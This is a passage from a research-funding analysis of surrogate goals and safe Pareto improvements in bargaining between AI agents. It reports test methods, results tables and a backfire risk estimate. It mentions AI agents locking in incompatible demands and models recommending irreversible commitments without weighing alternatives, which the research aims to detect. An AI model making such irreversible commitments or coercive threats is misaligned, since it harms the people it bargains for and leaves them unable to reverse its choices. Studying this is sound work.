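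They compared simple instructions with *fine-tuning*, which means further training on examples, and with a procedure in three steps:

1. One prompt asks the model whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
2. If it does, a separate prompt asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat.
3. A third prompt asks the model to respond to the rewritten version, without mentioning surrogate goals.

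The separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might refuse more often. The researchers also checked for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Approximate change in decisions about burning money without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions | Poor | Just over 5% with step-by-step reasoning, more than 10% without |
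| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three steps | Close to the best | 1–5% |

This is encouraging evidence that developers can give an AI agent a surrogate goal without greatly changing its other behaviour. But the models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and they could only give in or refuse. No opponent had to decide whether to trust the surrogate goal, so the tests do not show that a real threatener would switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

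DiGiovanni plans to test for a different risk, that models will mistakenly rule out safe Pareto improvements. The tests would look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, misunderstand the relevant ideas, or fail to gather information before a high-stakes decision. They would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that can delegate to others. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of cases, and acknowledges that results from current models may not apply to later ones.

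### How the research could backfire

Research on credible commitment could help people make threats as well as prevent conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk raised this possibility in 2019 and warned that idealized models of rationality can do harm if people apply them naively, as some critics think happened in Cold War strategy. Training an AI to avoid one bad commitment could also change its bargaining in unintended ways. This is one reason DiGiovanni focuses on narrow, unambiguous mistakes instead of trying to reshape how models bargain in general.

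A remedy may have flaws that its designers discover only later. DiGiovanni reports that an algorithm he and his colleagues published in 2024 needs reworking because it offers the other party a safe fallback unconditionally, which leaves that party with little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. The flaw was found on paper, with little harm done, but it could have been disastrous if AI systems had already bound themselves to the algorithm.

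A funder can include the risk that the programme backfires in the threshold. Suppose the $10 million programme has a 60% chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by 1%, a 20% chance of increasing it by 1%, and a 20% chance of having no effect. The average reduction is then 0.4% instead of 1%, so the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the programme rises from 2.5% to 6.25%. This changes the case much more than a likelihood ratio of 1.5 from history. The risk of backfiring also favours small tests and theoretical work before any attempt to change how widely used models behave.

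### What should change a funder's mind

New historical evidence should usually have a modest effect. If a newly discovered archive proved that lock-in caused the First World War, the likelihood ratio for the general lesson would reach 2 on the earlier figures. Even if we generously applied that ratio to the whole chance of catastrophe, the chance would rise from 2% to about 3.9%. Evidence from cases more like AI could have a larger effect.

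| Finding | What it should change |
|---|---|
| AI agents that can truly bind themselves often lock in incompatible demands, even when breakdown is very costly and they have had practice | Raise the estimated risk |
| Capable models find and use safe alternatives without being told about them | Lower the value of promoting those alternatives |
| Threateners refuse to switch to surrogate threats in realistic tests | Lower confidence in surrogate goals |
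| Surrogate goals work just as well when agents adopt them after making other commitments | Lower the urgency |
| Developers are about to adopt bargaining rules that will be hard to reverse | Raise the urgency |

The Center on Long-Term Risk has said it will put more effort into theory and preparing for AI-assisted research if the model tests prove uninformative. It also hopes to write a checklist of choices that could rule out safe Pareto improvements, but might abandon the checklist if most of the danger comes from broad race dynamics that it cannot fix.

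Funders could also agree before the tests begin on what would count as a disappointing result. For example, they might decide to stop supporting work on surrogate goals if, after two years of improvements, opponents in realistic negotiations accept them less than a tenth of the time. The figure would be a judgement, but choosing it in advance would make it harder to explain away failure or to treat any alarming transcript as proof that the work is needed.
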